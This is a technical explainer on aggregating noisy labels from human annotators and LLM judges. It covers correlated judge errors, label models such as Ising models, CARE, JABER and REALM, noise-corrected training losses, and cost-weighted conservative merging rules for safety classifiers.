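A developer who does not know where to look can review a random sample. Among 200 random items, about 190 are harmless. Two independent model labellers would both wrongly flag about two of those, while two identical ones would both flag 19, so the difference is obvious. Shared misses are much harder to measure because the sample contains only about ten harmful items. Independent labellers would both miss 0.2 of them on average and identical ones 1.5, so a sample of this size could easily show no difference.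 The most dangerous misses are among the items that nobody flags, and only about one in 1,100 of those items is harmful in this example.

### Measured correlations among AI judges

AI judges are language models that grade or compare pieces of text, often in panels. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested how much separate evidence a panel provides by having nine models from seven developers label the same items. The models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and two Llama 4 models. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each item already had labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the majority label as the correct answer.

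For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated phi, the correlation between their errors. Phi is 0 if the two judges make mistakes independently and 1 if they make mistakes on exactly the same items. On the main data set, the average over the 36 pairs was 0.391.

A formula from survey statistics turns this into an effective number of independent judges. If every judge's error has variance v and every pair has correlation φ, the average of k judges has an error variance of v × (1 + (k − 1)φ) ÷ k. For n independent judges it would be v ÷ n. Setting the two equal gives

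n = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, n is 2.18. As k grows, n approaches 1/φ, so even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent ones.

The table shows results for 1,000 items from each of four data sets. For the last column, Kohli simulated judges that had the same error patterns but voted independently, allowing for differences in how hard the items were.

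| Data set | Average phi | Effective judges | Majority vote | Best single judge | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does a sentence follow?) | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI (same task, other texts) | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI (which explanation fits?) | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench (which answer is better?) | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

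Even unanimous labels were wrong more often than they would have been if the judges' errors were independent. All nine judges chose the same label on 319 MNLI items, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong. With independent errors, the figure would have been about 0.02%.

Choosing models from different developers barely reduced the correlation between judges. It averaged 0.389 for models from different developers and about 0.436 for models from the same one. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers and had a correlation of 0.603. Rewording the question made almost no difference, while asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456.

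Some of the measured "errors" may be honest disagreement, since a third of the items came from those people disagreed on most. But on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent ones. Kohli also estimates that panels of ten people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges. That comparison favours people, because the human majority's answer is correct by definition.

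Weighting the votes recovered little of the lost accuracy. Dawid–Skene scored 70.7% on MNLI, below majority vote, and the best stable method closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting on any data set. On SNLI, however, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone closes 6.5 points of the 14-point gap. This is the same as giving one judge all the weight, so Kohli goes too far in concluding that the problem lies in the votes and that no weighting scheme can fix it. A developer needs trusted labels to find the best judge, but may gain more by dropping the others than by reweighting them.

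### Modelling which labellers vote together

One remedy is to include the dependence in the label model. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, borrow a model from physics that describes how neighbouring magnets align. Let Jⱼ be 1 if labeller j flags the item and 0 otherwise. For an item whose true label is y, the probability of a set of votes is proportional to

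exp( Σⱼ hⱼ(y) Jⱼ + Σⱼ<ₖ Wⱼₖ(y) Jⱼ Jₖ )

hⱼ(y) sets how readily labeller j flags items of class y. Wⱼₖ(y) is positive if labellers j and k tend to flag these items together and negative if they tend not to. Setting every W to zero makes the labellers' errors independent again.

In the simpler version, W is the same for harmful and harmless items. The pair terms then cancel when Bayes' rule is used to compare the two labels, leaving a weighted vote with corrected weights. The fuller version lets W differ between the labels, so agreement between two labellers can itself be evidence about the item.

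A constructed example shows how wrong a probability can be when it is calculated by assuming independence. Annotators 1 and 3 usually vote alike, while annotator 2 rarely votes "yes" with either of them. On one item, annotator 1 votes "no" and the other two vote "yes". The probability of "yes" is 3.8% under the true model, but 96.8% under a model that has the correct error rates and assumes independence. However, this combination of votes occurs on only about one item in 400. The loss over all eight possible combinations is much smaller, though still real, with the independence assumption raising the error rate from 13.8% to 16.2%.

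Balasubramanian and colleagues also prove that adding judges does not always remove the loss. In their construction, every judge is better than chance, but nearly the whole panel votes "negative" on a fixed share of the positive items. A rule that assumes independence treats that large majority as decisive and mislabels these items. The correct rule labels them positive, because only positive items produce negative majorities that large. In real panels, the size of the majority may not identify the true label so reliably.

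They tested the method with six judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and two Llama 4 models. They fitted each label model without true labels. The figures are average accuracies over 20 random trials.

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote assuming independence | Shared pair terms | Separate pair terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer a question? | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
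| Is a comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Is a summary correct? | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

These are large gains, though the comparison leaves out the best single judge, which beat every label model on three of Kohli's four data sets. The method also needs enough judges and items. Three labellers provide seven independent measurements, while the simpler version has ten unknowns and the fuller one 13, so neither could be estimated from the votes in the running example. Six judges provide 63 measurements for 28 or 43 unknowns. Even then, the software fits the model using an approximation that the proofs do not yet cover.

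### Separating quality from shared distractions

Judges may also make the same mistakes because something other than quality, such as length or formatting, influences all of them. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) treats each judge's score as a mixture of true quality and one or more of these hidden influences, called confounders.

1. Calculate which judges' scores remain related after accounting for all the other judges.
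2. Split this pattern into direct links between a few judges and a small number of hidden factors that affect many of them.
3. Decide which hidden factor is quality.
4. Combine the scores using the weights that belong to the quality factor.

The ambiguity about agreement returns in the third step. By default, CARE assumes that quality is the strongest influence the judges share. If length sways them more than quality does, the method will reward length. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking against a small set of human-rated items when this assumption is doubtful.

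The method has two versions. CARE-SVD uses relationships between pairs of judges and suits continuous scores. CARE-Tensor sorts the judges into three groups that should be independent given the hidden factors, then solves for those factors from three-way averages, much as the earlier method recovered accuracies from three labellers' votes.

Zhao and colleagues tested both with 11 to 20 small models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. CARE-SVD had the lowest average error on all six data sets with numerical ratings. On Yelp reviews, its error was 0.69, compared with 0.92 for majority vote and 1.04 for a simple average. The results on yes-or-no and preference tasks were less consistent, as these accuracies show.

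| Data set | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7% | 54.6% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| CivilComments (toxicity) | 69.1% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| PKU-BETTER | 70.1% | 55.1% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| PKU-SAFER | 69.8% | 54.8% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| SHP | 62.6% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Summarize | 60.0% | 70.5% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

CARE-Tensor beat majority vote on all six, while CARE-SVD scored lower than majority vote on three. Neither version was best everywhere, so a developer would need some labelled items to choose between them. On PKU-SAFER, an older label model called MACE scored slightly higher than both, at 73.5%.

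CARE also reduced some shared errors that people can trigger deliberately. When an answer consisted only of the words "Thought process:", majority vote marked it correct 67% of the time and CARE-Tensor never did. When the answer was just "Solution", majority vote marked it correct 56% of the time and CARE-Tensor did so 37% of the time.

Kohli argues that CARE faces the same limit as other ways of combining votes, but did not test it. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that modelling shared influences can recover more than Kohli's weighting methods did, at least with small judges. Whether that holds for a panel of frontier models is unclear.

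### Deciding which judgement to buy next

Ising models and CARE use votes that the developer already has. JABER, the system from Yang and colleagues, starts with one label and chooses whether to accept it, pay for another judge to inspect it, pay for a fresh label, send it to a final arbitrator or leave it unresolved.

The system keeps a table with the probability of each combination of "label correct or wrong" and "bias active or inactive", and updates it with Bayes' rule after each judgement. It then works through the possible results of the next several actions and picks the action with the lowest expected cost, including the penalty for a wrong final label.

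The best next step can depend on the probability of each combination of label correctness and bias, which the two separate probabilities don't determine. Suppose the label has a 50% chance of being correct and the bias has a 50% chance of being active. If most of the probability lies on "correct, no bias" and "wrong, biased", another inspection may be useless, so a fresh label is the better choice. If most of it lies on "correct, biased" and "wrong, no bias", an inspection easily distinguishes the two.

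JABER assumes that the bias stays the same throughout an item's review, that judgements are independent once the label's correctness and the bias are known, and that the developer knows how reliable and how biased each action is. The bias also has to affect a fresh label differently from how it affects an inspection, or the fresh label provides no new way to tell the explanations apart.

In simulations that met these assumptions, JABER's expected cost was 4.65% lower on average than that of a version with separate probabilities. Yang and colleagues also tested it on factual claims from FEVER, a fact-checking data set, using 16 claims to set the parameters and 40 for the test. They gave the inspecting and relabelling models the same background note, which was sometimes wrong. One claim denied that *The Hobbit* came out on 21 September 1937, and its initial label, "refuted", was correct. The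 note gave the date as 22 September, so both models chose the wrong label, and JABER's estimate of the probability that the wrong label was correct reached 75.6%. JABER still sent the claim to an arbitrating model that had not seen the note. That model searched for evidence itself and restored the correct label.

Neither JABER nor the version with separate probabilities made any errors on the 40 claims, but the latter cost 2.7% more. The version that ignored bias had lower fees but made one error, and its total cost was higher only because of the penalty for that error. A plan that fixed the order of checks in advance took the same actions as JABER throughout.

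Other tests showed that JABER's advantage depends on costs and calibration. When Yang and colleagues lowered the penalties for wrong and unresolved labels, JABER cost 19% more than the version with separate probabilities. On a set of health questions where relabelling was cheap and 92.5% accurate, the best policy was to relabel everything. In a harder version, the calibration items suggested that new labels would be right 72.7% of the time, so JABER left every question unresolved. The new labels were actually right 80% of the time, and when they were cheap, always buying one would have cost less.

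## Training a classifier on merged labels

Once every item has a merged label, the developer trains a classifier on the content of the items. The classifier averages out some of the errors in the merged labels and learns others as if they were correct, depending on the form of the labels and the kind of noise in them.

### Hard and soft labels

A hard label is a plain "harmful" or "harmless". A soft label is a probability, such as the 41% that Bayes' rule gave to an item that the contractor and the model labeller flagged and the expert passed. A classifier can train on either. If q is the label and p is the probability of "harmful" that the classifier outputs, the usual training loss for one item is

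loss = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

With a hard label, q is 1 or 0, and the loss falls as p approaches q. With q = 0.41, the loss is lowest at p = 0.41. For a group of items that the classifier can't distinguish, the loss is lowest when p is the average of their labels.

In the running example, 32 of the 79 items with that disputed combination of votes are harmful. Hard labels put all 79 in the same category, while soft labels of 0.41 add up to the correct 32. Over all 10,000 items, the soft labels add up to 500 harmful items, compared with 539 for majority vote and 461 for a 50% cutoff on the probabilities. Hard labels also treat an item that all three labellers flagged (99.7% likely to be harmful) the same as one that only the expert and the model labeller flagged (84%). But soft labels depend on the label model, and if it counts copies of one labeller as independent, the classifier trains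 on overconfident labels.

The developer can also skip merging and train on every vote separately. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) compares this with training on majority votes in a simplified mathematical model, where labellers apply the same underlying rule but vote less consistently on borderline items. If the classifier's assumptions about how people vote are correct, training on all m votes per item shrinks the variance of the learned decision boundary in proportion to 1/m, compared with 1/√m for majority vote. Going from one labeller to 100 then cuts the variance about a hundredfold with all the votes and about tenfold with the majority. If the assumptions are wrong, extra votes per item stop reducing the variance when the classifier trains on all of them, while majority vote keeps its slower rate. In the paper's experiments, on two real data sets and one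 partly synthetic one, the classifiers trained on all the votes made fewer errors and had better-calibrated probabilities.

Majority vote distorts the probabilities a classifier learns because it exaggerates agreement. If each of nine labellers has a 70% chance of flagging a comment, the majority flags it 90% of the time, and a classifier trained on majority labels learns to predict 90%. The 70% figure is more useful if 30% of careful readers find the comment harmless, but 90% is closer to the truth if the comment has a clear true label and the minority were careless.

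### The probability a classifier learns

Let η(x) be the probability that an item with content x is truly harmful, s the labeller's sensitivity and f its false-positive rate. Suppose the noise depends only on the true class. An item can then receive a "harmful" label in two ways. It is harmful and the labeller catches it, with probability s × η(x), or it is harmless and the labeller wrongly flags it, with probability f × (1 − η(x)). Adding these gives the probability that a classifier learns from enough data:

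P(label is "harmful" | x) = f + (s − f) × η(x)

*Integrated Weak Learning* (Hayes, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses the same relation for any number of categories. A classifier trained only on the model labeller's votes learns 0.10 + 0.75η(x), so its output stays between 10% and 85%, even for obvious items. The ranking of items does not change as long as s is greater than f, which is enough for a developer who only wants the most suspicious items at the top of a queue. But a 50% cutoff on the classifier's output no longer corresponds to a true probability of 50%.

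| Training labels | Learned probability | True probability when the output is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.02 + 0.88η | 55% |
| Contractor | 0.05 + 0.70η | 64% |
| Model labeller | 0.10 + 0.75η | 53% |
| Majority vote | 0.008 + 0.922η | 53% |
| Soft labels | 0.008 + 0.841η | 59% |

At a 50% cutoff, a classifier trained on the contractor's labels flags only items whose true probability of harm is above 64%. Cautious merging rules such as any-flag lower that threshold.

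The soft labels in the last row have the correct total, but they distort the labels of individual items more than majority vote does. The label model uses only the votes, so it starts every item at the same 5% probability of harm. Items with obviously harmful content get an average soft label of only 85%, and the classifier learns to predict 85% for them.

The formula also shows how a classifier can become more accurate than its labels. Suppose 1,000 posts are minor variations on the same threat. The contractor flags about 750 of them and misses the rest at random. The classifier learns a probability of about 75% for this kind of post, which is above the cutoff, so it flags all 1,000. This works because the contractor's misses don't depend on the wording. If the contractor always missed one variation, the classifier would learn to miss it too.

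### Correcting the loss

A developer who knows s and f can undo the distortion by rearranging the formula:

η(x) = (output − f) ÷ (s − f)

For the model labeller, an output of 70% becomes (0.70 − 0.10) ÷ 0.75 = 80%, and an output of 25% becomes 20%. The correction can also happen during training. The classifier estimates η(x), the formula converts this estimate into the probability of a "harmful" label, and the loss compares that probability with the actual label. Hayes and colleagues show that this recovers the true probabilities when the error rates are known and the labels carry some information, which for two classes means that s and f differ.

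Natarajan and colleagues proposed another method in 2013, which changes the loss itself. Let L₁ be the loss if the item is truly harmful and L₀ the loss if it is truly harmless. The developer wants to charge a loss A for each "harmful" label and B for each "harmless" label so that the average charge equals the true loss:

- for harmful items, s × A + (1 − s) × B = L₁
- for harmless items, f × A + (1 − f) × B = L₀

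Solving the two equations gives

A = [(1 − f) × L₁ − (1 − s) × L₀] ÷ (s − f)

B = [s × L₀ − f × L₁] ÷ (s − f)

For the model labeller, A = 1.2L₁ − 0.2L₀ and B = 1.13L₀ − 0.13L₁. On average, the negative terms cancel the effect of wrong labels. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) points out that these weights become unstable when a labeller is little better than chance. If s is 55% and f is 45%, A is 5.5L₁ − 4.5L₀, so a single mistaken flag can have a large effect on the classifier.

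Khetan and colleagues instead weight L₁ by the probability that the item is harmful, given its votes, and L₀ by the probability that it is harmless. These weights always lie between 0 and 1. With the usual loss, this is the same as training on soft labels, so training is more stable, but the distortion in the last row of the table above remains.

Both corrections fail when the noise depends on the item. Suppose a tenth of harmless posts are about border control, and the model labeller wrongly flags half of them. Its overall false-positive rate can still be 10% if it flags 5.6% of the other harmless posts. The classifier learns to output 50% for harmless border posts, and the correction turns this into (0.50 − 0.10) ÷ 0.75 = 53%, so the classifier flags them all. For the other harmless posts, the corrected probability is an impossible −6%. More labels from the same model would only reinforce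 this pattern in the classifier. The developer would need expert labels on border posts to estimate a separate false-positive rate for them.

### Learning reliability and the classifier together

The methods described so far estimate the labellers' reliability first and then train the classifier. Raykar and colleagues combined the two steps in 2010. Their method resembles the Dawid–Skene algorithm, but the starting probability that an item is harmful is the classifier's prediction for that item instead of the overall share of harmful items. Each round updates both the classifier and the labellers' error rates.

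Using the classifier's prediction as the starting probability can change a merged label considerably. The votes on the disputed item multiply its odds of being harmful by 13, which raises a starting probability of 5% to 41%. If the classifier gives the item a 30% probability from its content, the result is 85%, and if it gives 1%, the result is 12%. But an error shared by the classifier and the model labeller can reinforce itself. A classifier that has learned from the model labeller to associate border posts with harm will give them a high starting probability, which makes the labeller's false flags look correct.

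Neural networks can do the same job with a small output layer for each labeller. The main network predicts the true label, and each labeller's layer holds their error rates and converts the prediction into a probability for their vote. Training adjusts the main network and these layers together so that the predicted votes match the real ones. Afterwards, the developer discards the extra layers and keeps the main network. The basic version of Hayes and colleagues' method has this structure. Khetan and colleagues warn that an earlier design with a separate layer for each expert would not scale to thousands of crowdworkers.

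When the error rates are unknown, many combinations of classifier and error rates can fit the votes equally well. For example, if a labeller flags some kinds of item 85% of the time and others 10% of the time, it may be making errors on clear-cut items, or it may be perfect and the items uncertain. Hayes and colleagues prove that weak labels alone do not guarantee the right answer, even with several labellers.

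Letting the error rates vary with the item makes the method more realistic but worsens this problem, because a model with sufficiently flexible error rates can fit every vote without using the true label. Hayes and colleagues limited this flexibility and found that the item-dependent version improved results. Expert labels help in either version because the main network trains on them directly. With a small number of expert labels in addition to weak labels, the joint method scored 2 to 5 F1 points higher than methods that merged the labels first.

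Khetan and colleagues' algorithm can estimate reliability even when each item has only one label. Dawid–Skene cannot, because nobody ever disagrees and every labeller looks perfect. *Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion* (2019) lays out the algorithm in these steps:

1. Start with the average of each item's votes as its soft label.
2. Train the classifier on the soft labels.
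3. Treat the classifier's predictions as the truth and count how often each labeller agrees with them, which gives new error rates.
4. Recalculate the soft labels from the votes and the new error rates, then return to step 2.

Suppose half the labellers are always right and the other half guess between two equally common categories. A classifier that is 90% accurate will agree with the accurate labellers on 90% of items and with the guessers on about half. The difference becomes clear once each labeller has labelled enough items. This comparison fails if the classifier memorises the wrong labels, because it will then agree with everyone.

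### REALM

Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, apply joint learning to the fine-tuning of language models. They give each labeller a single number β between 0 and 1. For a task with K categories, the probability that the labeller chooses category y is

β × P(y | x) + (1 − β) ÷ K

where P(y | x) is the language model's prediction. The labeller follows the model's prediction with probability β and otherwise guesses at random. Training adjusts the model and all the β values together to make the observed labels as probable as possible. Labels from a labeller with a low β then have little influence. The method needs to know who gave each label, but it needs no expert labels and works when each item has only one vote.

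With two categories, this is the learned-probability formula with a sensitivity of (1 + β) ÷ 2 and a false-positive rate of (1 − β) ÷ 2. A labeller with 90% accuracy therefore has a β of 0.8. In REALM, a labeller's error rate must be the same on harmful and harmless items, so the method cannot represent the contractor, who is wrong far more often on harmful ones.

Ghiasvand and colleagues compared REALM with merging the labels first, using four data sets with real human labels: personal attacks on Wikipedia, toxicity on Wikipedia, the tone of film reviews, and emotions in Reddit comments. The table shows test accuracy for a language model with 250 million parameters. "Unweighted" means training on every available label without accounting for who gave it.

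| Data set | One label per item: REALM | Unweighted | All labels: REALM | Unweighted | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks | 92.4 | 84.7 | 93.5 | 84.6 | 84.9 | 91.6 |
| Toxicity | 67.8 | 63.7 | 73.1 | 70.8 | 66.6 | 69.9 |
| Film reviews | 87.0 | 84.2 | 89.3 | 88.2 | 86.7 | 88.6 |
| Emotions | 62.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 61.3 | 61.6 | 60.6 |

On the first three data sets, REALM beat Dawid–Skene by 0.7 to 3.2 points with the smaller model and by 1.0 to 3.4 points with one about three times as large. Its advantage was larger when each item had only one label, which leaves majority vote and Dawid–Skene with nothing to merge.

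These data sets favour REALM because Ghiasvand and colleagues kept only the labellers who agreed most and least with the expert labels, which made the gap in quality unusually wide. For personal attacks, for example, they kept the top 150 and bottom 150. On the Reddit data, where trained raters were about equally good, REALM made almost no difference. A well-screened workforce should produce results closer to those on the Reddit data.

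Simulated labels produced larger gains, but some of those gains are misleading. In the hardest simulation, one labeller was right 90% of the time and two were right 10% of the time. On a two-choice question, those two would nearly always choose the wrong answer, although the paper calls them "near-random". On PIQA, a data set of two-choice questions about everyday physics, the largest model scored 26% with unweighted training, far below chance, and 76% with REALM. The paper reports that the average gain over five data sets grew with model size, from 6.7 to 10.5 to 17.3 points. Most of that growth comes from PIQA. Without it, the gains are 8.0, 8.3 and 9.0 points.

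REALM ranked the simulated labellers correctly in every case, but its estimates were poor when there were only two categories. On PIQA, it gave the reliable labeller a β of 0.28, though that labeller's 90% accuracy implies 0.8. Ghiasvand and colleagues explain that, with two categories, random guessing is hard to distinguish from an uncertain model. Since many safety classifiers have only two categories, "harmful" and "harmless", their developers should not treat β as a measure of a labeller's accuracy.

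### One label each or several

A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between labelling many items once and labelling fewer items repeatedly. According to Khetan and colleagues, Sheng and colleagues found in 2008 that the better choice depends on what a new item costs compared with a new label. If an item costs u, a label costs c and each item gets r labels, a budget of B pays for B ÷ (u + rc) items. If items are free and labels cost 10 cents, $1,000 pays for 10,000 items labelled once or 3,333 labelled three times. If each item is a medical scan that costs $1 to obtain, the same budget pays for 909 items labelled once or 769 labelled three times, a reduction of only 15%.

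Whether to label more items once or fewer items several times also depends on the labellers' quality. Khetan and colleagues prove that, with their algorithm, labelling more items once is better when quality is above a threshold. With poorer labellers, repeated labels can be worth the cost. Their experiments used image data sets with simulated workers and one with real crowd labels. When unlabelled images cost almost nothing, the best use of a fixed budget was to label as many images as possible once each.

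The table shows what the developer gives up either way in the running example. It assumes a budget of 10,000 contractor labels, items that cost nothing, and contractors who have the same error rates and make mistakes independently.

| Plan | Items | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, missed | Harmless, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label each | 10,000 | 375 | 125 | 475 |
| Three labels each, majority vote | 3,333 | 141 | 26 | 23 |
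| One label each, two more if flagged | 8,500 | 299 | 126 | 39 |

Labelling each item once finds the most harmful examples, but more than half of the flagged items are harmless. Labelling each item three times gives much cleaner data but fewer than half as many harmful examples. The third plan, which checks only flagged items, keeps most of the harmful examples and removes most of the false flags. It cannot recover harmful items that the first contractor missed, so the classifier still trains on those items labelled as harmless.

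### How much weak labels add to expert ones

Researchers who test methods for weak labels usually also have some expert labels, which they use to choose settings and decide when to stop training. *Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) compared five of these methods with fine-tuning a language model directly on the expert labels. The comparison used eight English-language data sets, with weak labels that came mostly from simple rules. Fine-tuning on the expert labels beat all the weak-label methods in almost every case. Without any expert labels, the weak-label methods did little or no better than the weak labels themselves.

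Direct fine-tuning needed few expert labels to catch up with COSINE, one of the best weak-label methods. COSINE was still ahead when there were fewer than five expert labels per category, but with 10 to 20, direct fine-tuning had caught up on most of the text-classification tasks. On the hardest task, finding 18 kinds of name in text, it needed 400 expert-labelled sentences, 0.3% of the number of weakly labelled sentences that COSINE used.

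Training on both kinds of label worked better than using the expert labels only to choose settings. The simplest approach, fine-tuning on the weak labels and then on the expert ones, matched or beat the more complicated methods. But with 50 expert labels per category, starting with weak labels improved results by less than one point on six of the eight data sets. The expert labels helped most when many of them contradicted the weak labels, and results fell sharply when more than 70% agreed. A developer may therefore gain more by asking experts to label items whose weak labels look wrong than by asking them to confirm easy ones.

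Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) replied in *Stronger Than You Think* that the data sets were too easy. They reproduced the earlier result on six of them, and on four, training on expert labels alone matched training on merged labels with fewer than 200 expert labels. They then tested harder tasks, with many categories, rare categories or specialist subject matter. Matching merged labels took more than 1,000 expert labels for bank customers' questions in 77 categories and for product reviews in 31.

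Part of this disagreement arises because the two papers count labels differently. A thousand labels over 77 categories is only 13 per category, which is close to the 10 to 20 that Zhu and colleagues reported. Another result from Zhang and colleagues is harder to explain this way and is closer to safety work. They classified unfair clauses in terms of service, where over 90% of sentences belonged to one category. With 200 expert labels, a model trained first on majority-vote weak labels had an F1 score of 58, compared with 35 for a model trained on the expert labels alone, although elsewhere they put the gap at only 5%. In data this unbalanced, 200 random expert labels contain few examples of the rare categories, while rules can be used to search thousands of sentences for them.

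Better rules also made weak labels more useful. On a data set about chemicals and proteins, Zhang and colleagues revised the rules with help from a neuroscience student, which raised the accuracy of the merged labels from 55% to 63% on items that received one. The number of expert labels needed to match the weak labels doubled, from about 800 to 1,600. But writing rules also uses expert labels. Zhang and colleagues looked through 250 labelled examples to write the product-review rules, and a developer could also have trained a classifier on those examples.

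### Cheap AI labels at scale

Both of those papers relied on rules for most of their weak labels, and an LLM can label far more varied items than rules can. Hakimi and colleagues compared classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels with classifiers trained on crowdworkers' labels, using German TikTok comments. The 3,800 human labels cost $316. GPT-5.2 labelled the whole pool for about $29, which provided 24,774 training labels. Using another model to select comments on immigration cost about $6 more. The table shows the macro-F1 of four pretrained language models, which is the average of their F1 scores for hostile and other comments.

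| Model | 3,800 human labels | 3,800 AI labels | 24,774 AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernGBERT | 72.6 | 76.0 | 77.1 |
| gbert-base | 73.5 | 73.6 | 75.9 |
| xlm-r-base | 72.5 | 72.4 | 75.2 |
| german-bert | 74.0 | 73.6 | 71.8 |

With equal numbers of labels, the AI labels were clearly better for one model and about as good for the other three. With the larger set, AI labels were better for three models, but german-bert got worse. Each human training label came from a single crowdworker, so the comparison doesn't test merged human labels. Merging several votes per comment could have produced better labels at a higher cost. Hakimi and colleagues also tried to improve results with human labels through active learning, where the classifier picks the comments it would learn most from, but none of the four versions reliably beat choosing comments at random.

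The classifiers trained on AI labels were more confident when they were wrong than those trained on human labels. With human labels, 2% to 14% of errors had a confidence above 90%, depending on the model. With the large set of GPT-5.2 labels, the range was 11% to 30%, and with labels from Qwen3.5, an open model, it was 21% to 39%. If a moderation team sent only low-confidence items to human reviewers, more of the mistakes would bypass review.

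The learned-probability formula may partly explain why the classifiers trained on AI labels were more confident. Crowdworkers' careless mistakes are fairly random, so they pull a classifier's outputs away from 0% and 100%. An LLM's mistakes tend to depend on the comment's wording, so a classifier can learn them as a consistent pattern. But the AI-labelled training set was also more than six times as large, which may itself have made the classifiers more confident.

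AI labels were much less useful in a harder task with more categories. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques*, trained a classifier to match descriptions of software vulnerabilities with the techniques attackers could use to exploit them. They had expert labels for 1,207 vulnerabilities and used an LLM to label up to 984 more. The LLM's agreement with the experts was only about 0.39. Adding its labels did not reliably improve the classifier in any amount they tested, and adding the largest set lowered macro-F1 by 0.04, mainly because the classifier did worse on rare techniques. Adding more expert labels improved every measure.

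They reached this conclusion after two wrong ones. A single training run suggested that the AI labels made the classifier worse, and an average over five runs suggested a small but consistent benefit. Both times, they had picked the best version of the classifier by its score on a test set of just 121 vulnerabilities, and chance affected that choice more than the AI labels affected performance. When they repeated the experiment and used separate data to choose the version, the apparent benefit disappeared.

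## Resolving disagreement towards the cautious label

When labellers disagree about an item, a developer can use majority vote or a label model to estimate which label is more likely to be right, or can choose the label by considering which mistake would be worse. Conservative merging takes the second approach, resolving doubt or disagreement towards the label that is worse to miss. For example, a team that fears missed threats far more than wrongly removed posts might label a post harmful if even one labeller flags it.

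### Three meanings of "conservative"

Researchers use the word "conservative" for three different policies, and these can give the same item opposite labels.

In safety work, being cautious usually means avoiding missed harm. The strictest version is the any-flag rule, which labels an item "harmful" if any labeller flags it. Milder versions take the most severe label when labellers grade items on a scale, break ties towards "harmful", or count an "unsure" vote as "harmful". If every item has exactly two votes, every disagreement is a tie, so breaking ties towards "harmful" is the same as the any-flag rule. With four votes, an item needs two flags to be labelled "harmful" under the tie-breaking rule.

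"Conservative" can also mean avoiding doubtful labels, as the unanimity rule does for "harmful" ones. Some developers instead drop every item that labellers disagree on, which also keeps doubtful "harmless" labels out of the training data.

In research on cleaning data sets, caution means avoiding the loss of good data. In *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, Brodley and Friedl (1999) trained several classifiers on part of a data set and had them predict the labels of the rest. They rotated the parts until every item had predictions. Their majority filter discards an item if more than half of the classifiers disagree with its label, while their consensus filter discards it only if all of them do.

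Suppose three such classifiers make independent errors, each disputing 10% of correct labels and accepting 20% of wrong ones. In a set of 10,000 items with 500 wrong labels, the majority filter discards 266 correctly labelled items and keeps 52 wrongly labelled ones. The consensus filter discards only about 10 correctly labelled items but keeps 244 wrongly labelled ones. Brodley and Friedl recommend the consensus filter when data are scarce and the majority filter when they are plentiful. They also warn that a genuine exception can look like a labelling error. In safety data, an unusual threat may resemble a harmless post that someone mislabelled.

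Ties can also go to the most common label. *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026) describes a system for detecting harmful German posts that takes a majority of nine votes and breaks ties towards the most common class. Some of the votes come from a specialist model that never predicts that class. Its votes can change the result only when the other models split, so the system's extra sensitivity to rare classes comes from including this model rather than from the tie rule.

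### What each rule costs

The table applies five rules to the running example. In the last column, a missed harmful item counts as much as ten false flags.

| An item is labelled harmful if | Harmful, missed | Harmless, flagged | Share of flags that are correct | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone flags it (any-flag) | 2 | 1,540 | 24% | 1,559 |
| The expert flags it, or both others do | 18 | 237 | 67% | 418 |
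| At least two flag it (majority vote) | 35 | 74 | 86% | 424 |
| The expert and at least one other flag it | 67 | 28 | 94% | 696 |
| Everyone flags it (unanimity) | 213 | 1 | 99.7% | 2,132 |

Labelling an item harmful if any labeller flags it catches 99.6% of the harmful items, but more than three-quarters of the flags are wrong. Requiring unanimity produces almost no false flags but catches only 57% of the harmful items. If a missed harmful item counts ten times as much as a false flag, both rules have several times the weighted error of majority vote.

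The rule with the lowest expected loss depends on p, the probability that an item is harmful given its votes. Passing the item has an expected loss of 10p, and flagging it has an expected loss of 1 − p, so flagging is better when p is above 1/11, or 9.1%. An item that only the expert flags has a 9.4% probability of being harmful, which is just above this threshold. Items that only the contractor or only the model labeller flags have probabilities of 1.3% and 1.2% respectively, which are far below it. This gives the second rule in the table, although its advantage over majority vote is tiny.

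The same calculation gives the best rule for other costs:

| Cost of a miss, in false flags | Best rule |
|---|---|
| 0.2 to 1.5 | The expert and at least one other |
| 1.5 to 9.6 | Majority vote |
| 9.6 to 74 | The expert, or both others |
| 74 to 83 | The expert or the contractor |
| 83 to about 4,200 | Any-flag |
| Above about 4,200 | Flag everything |

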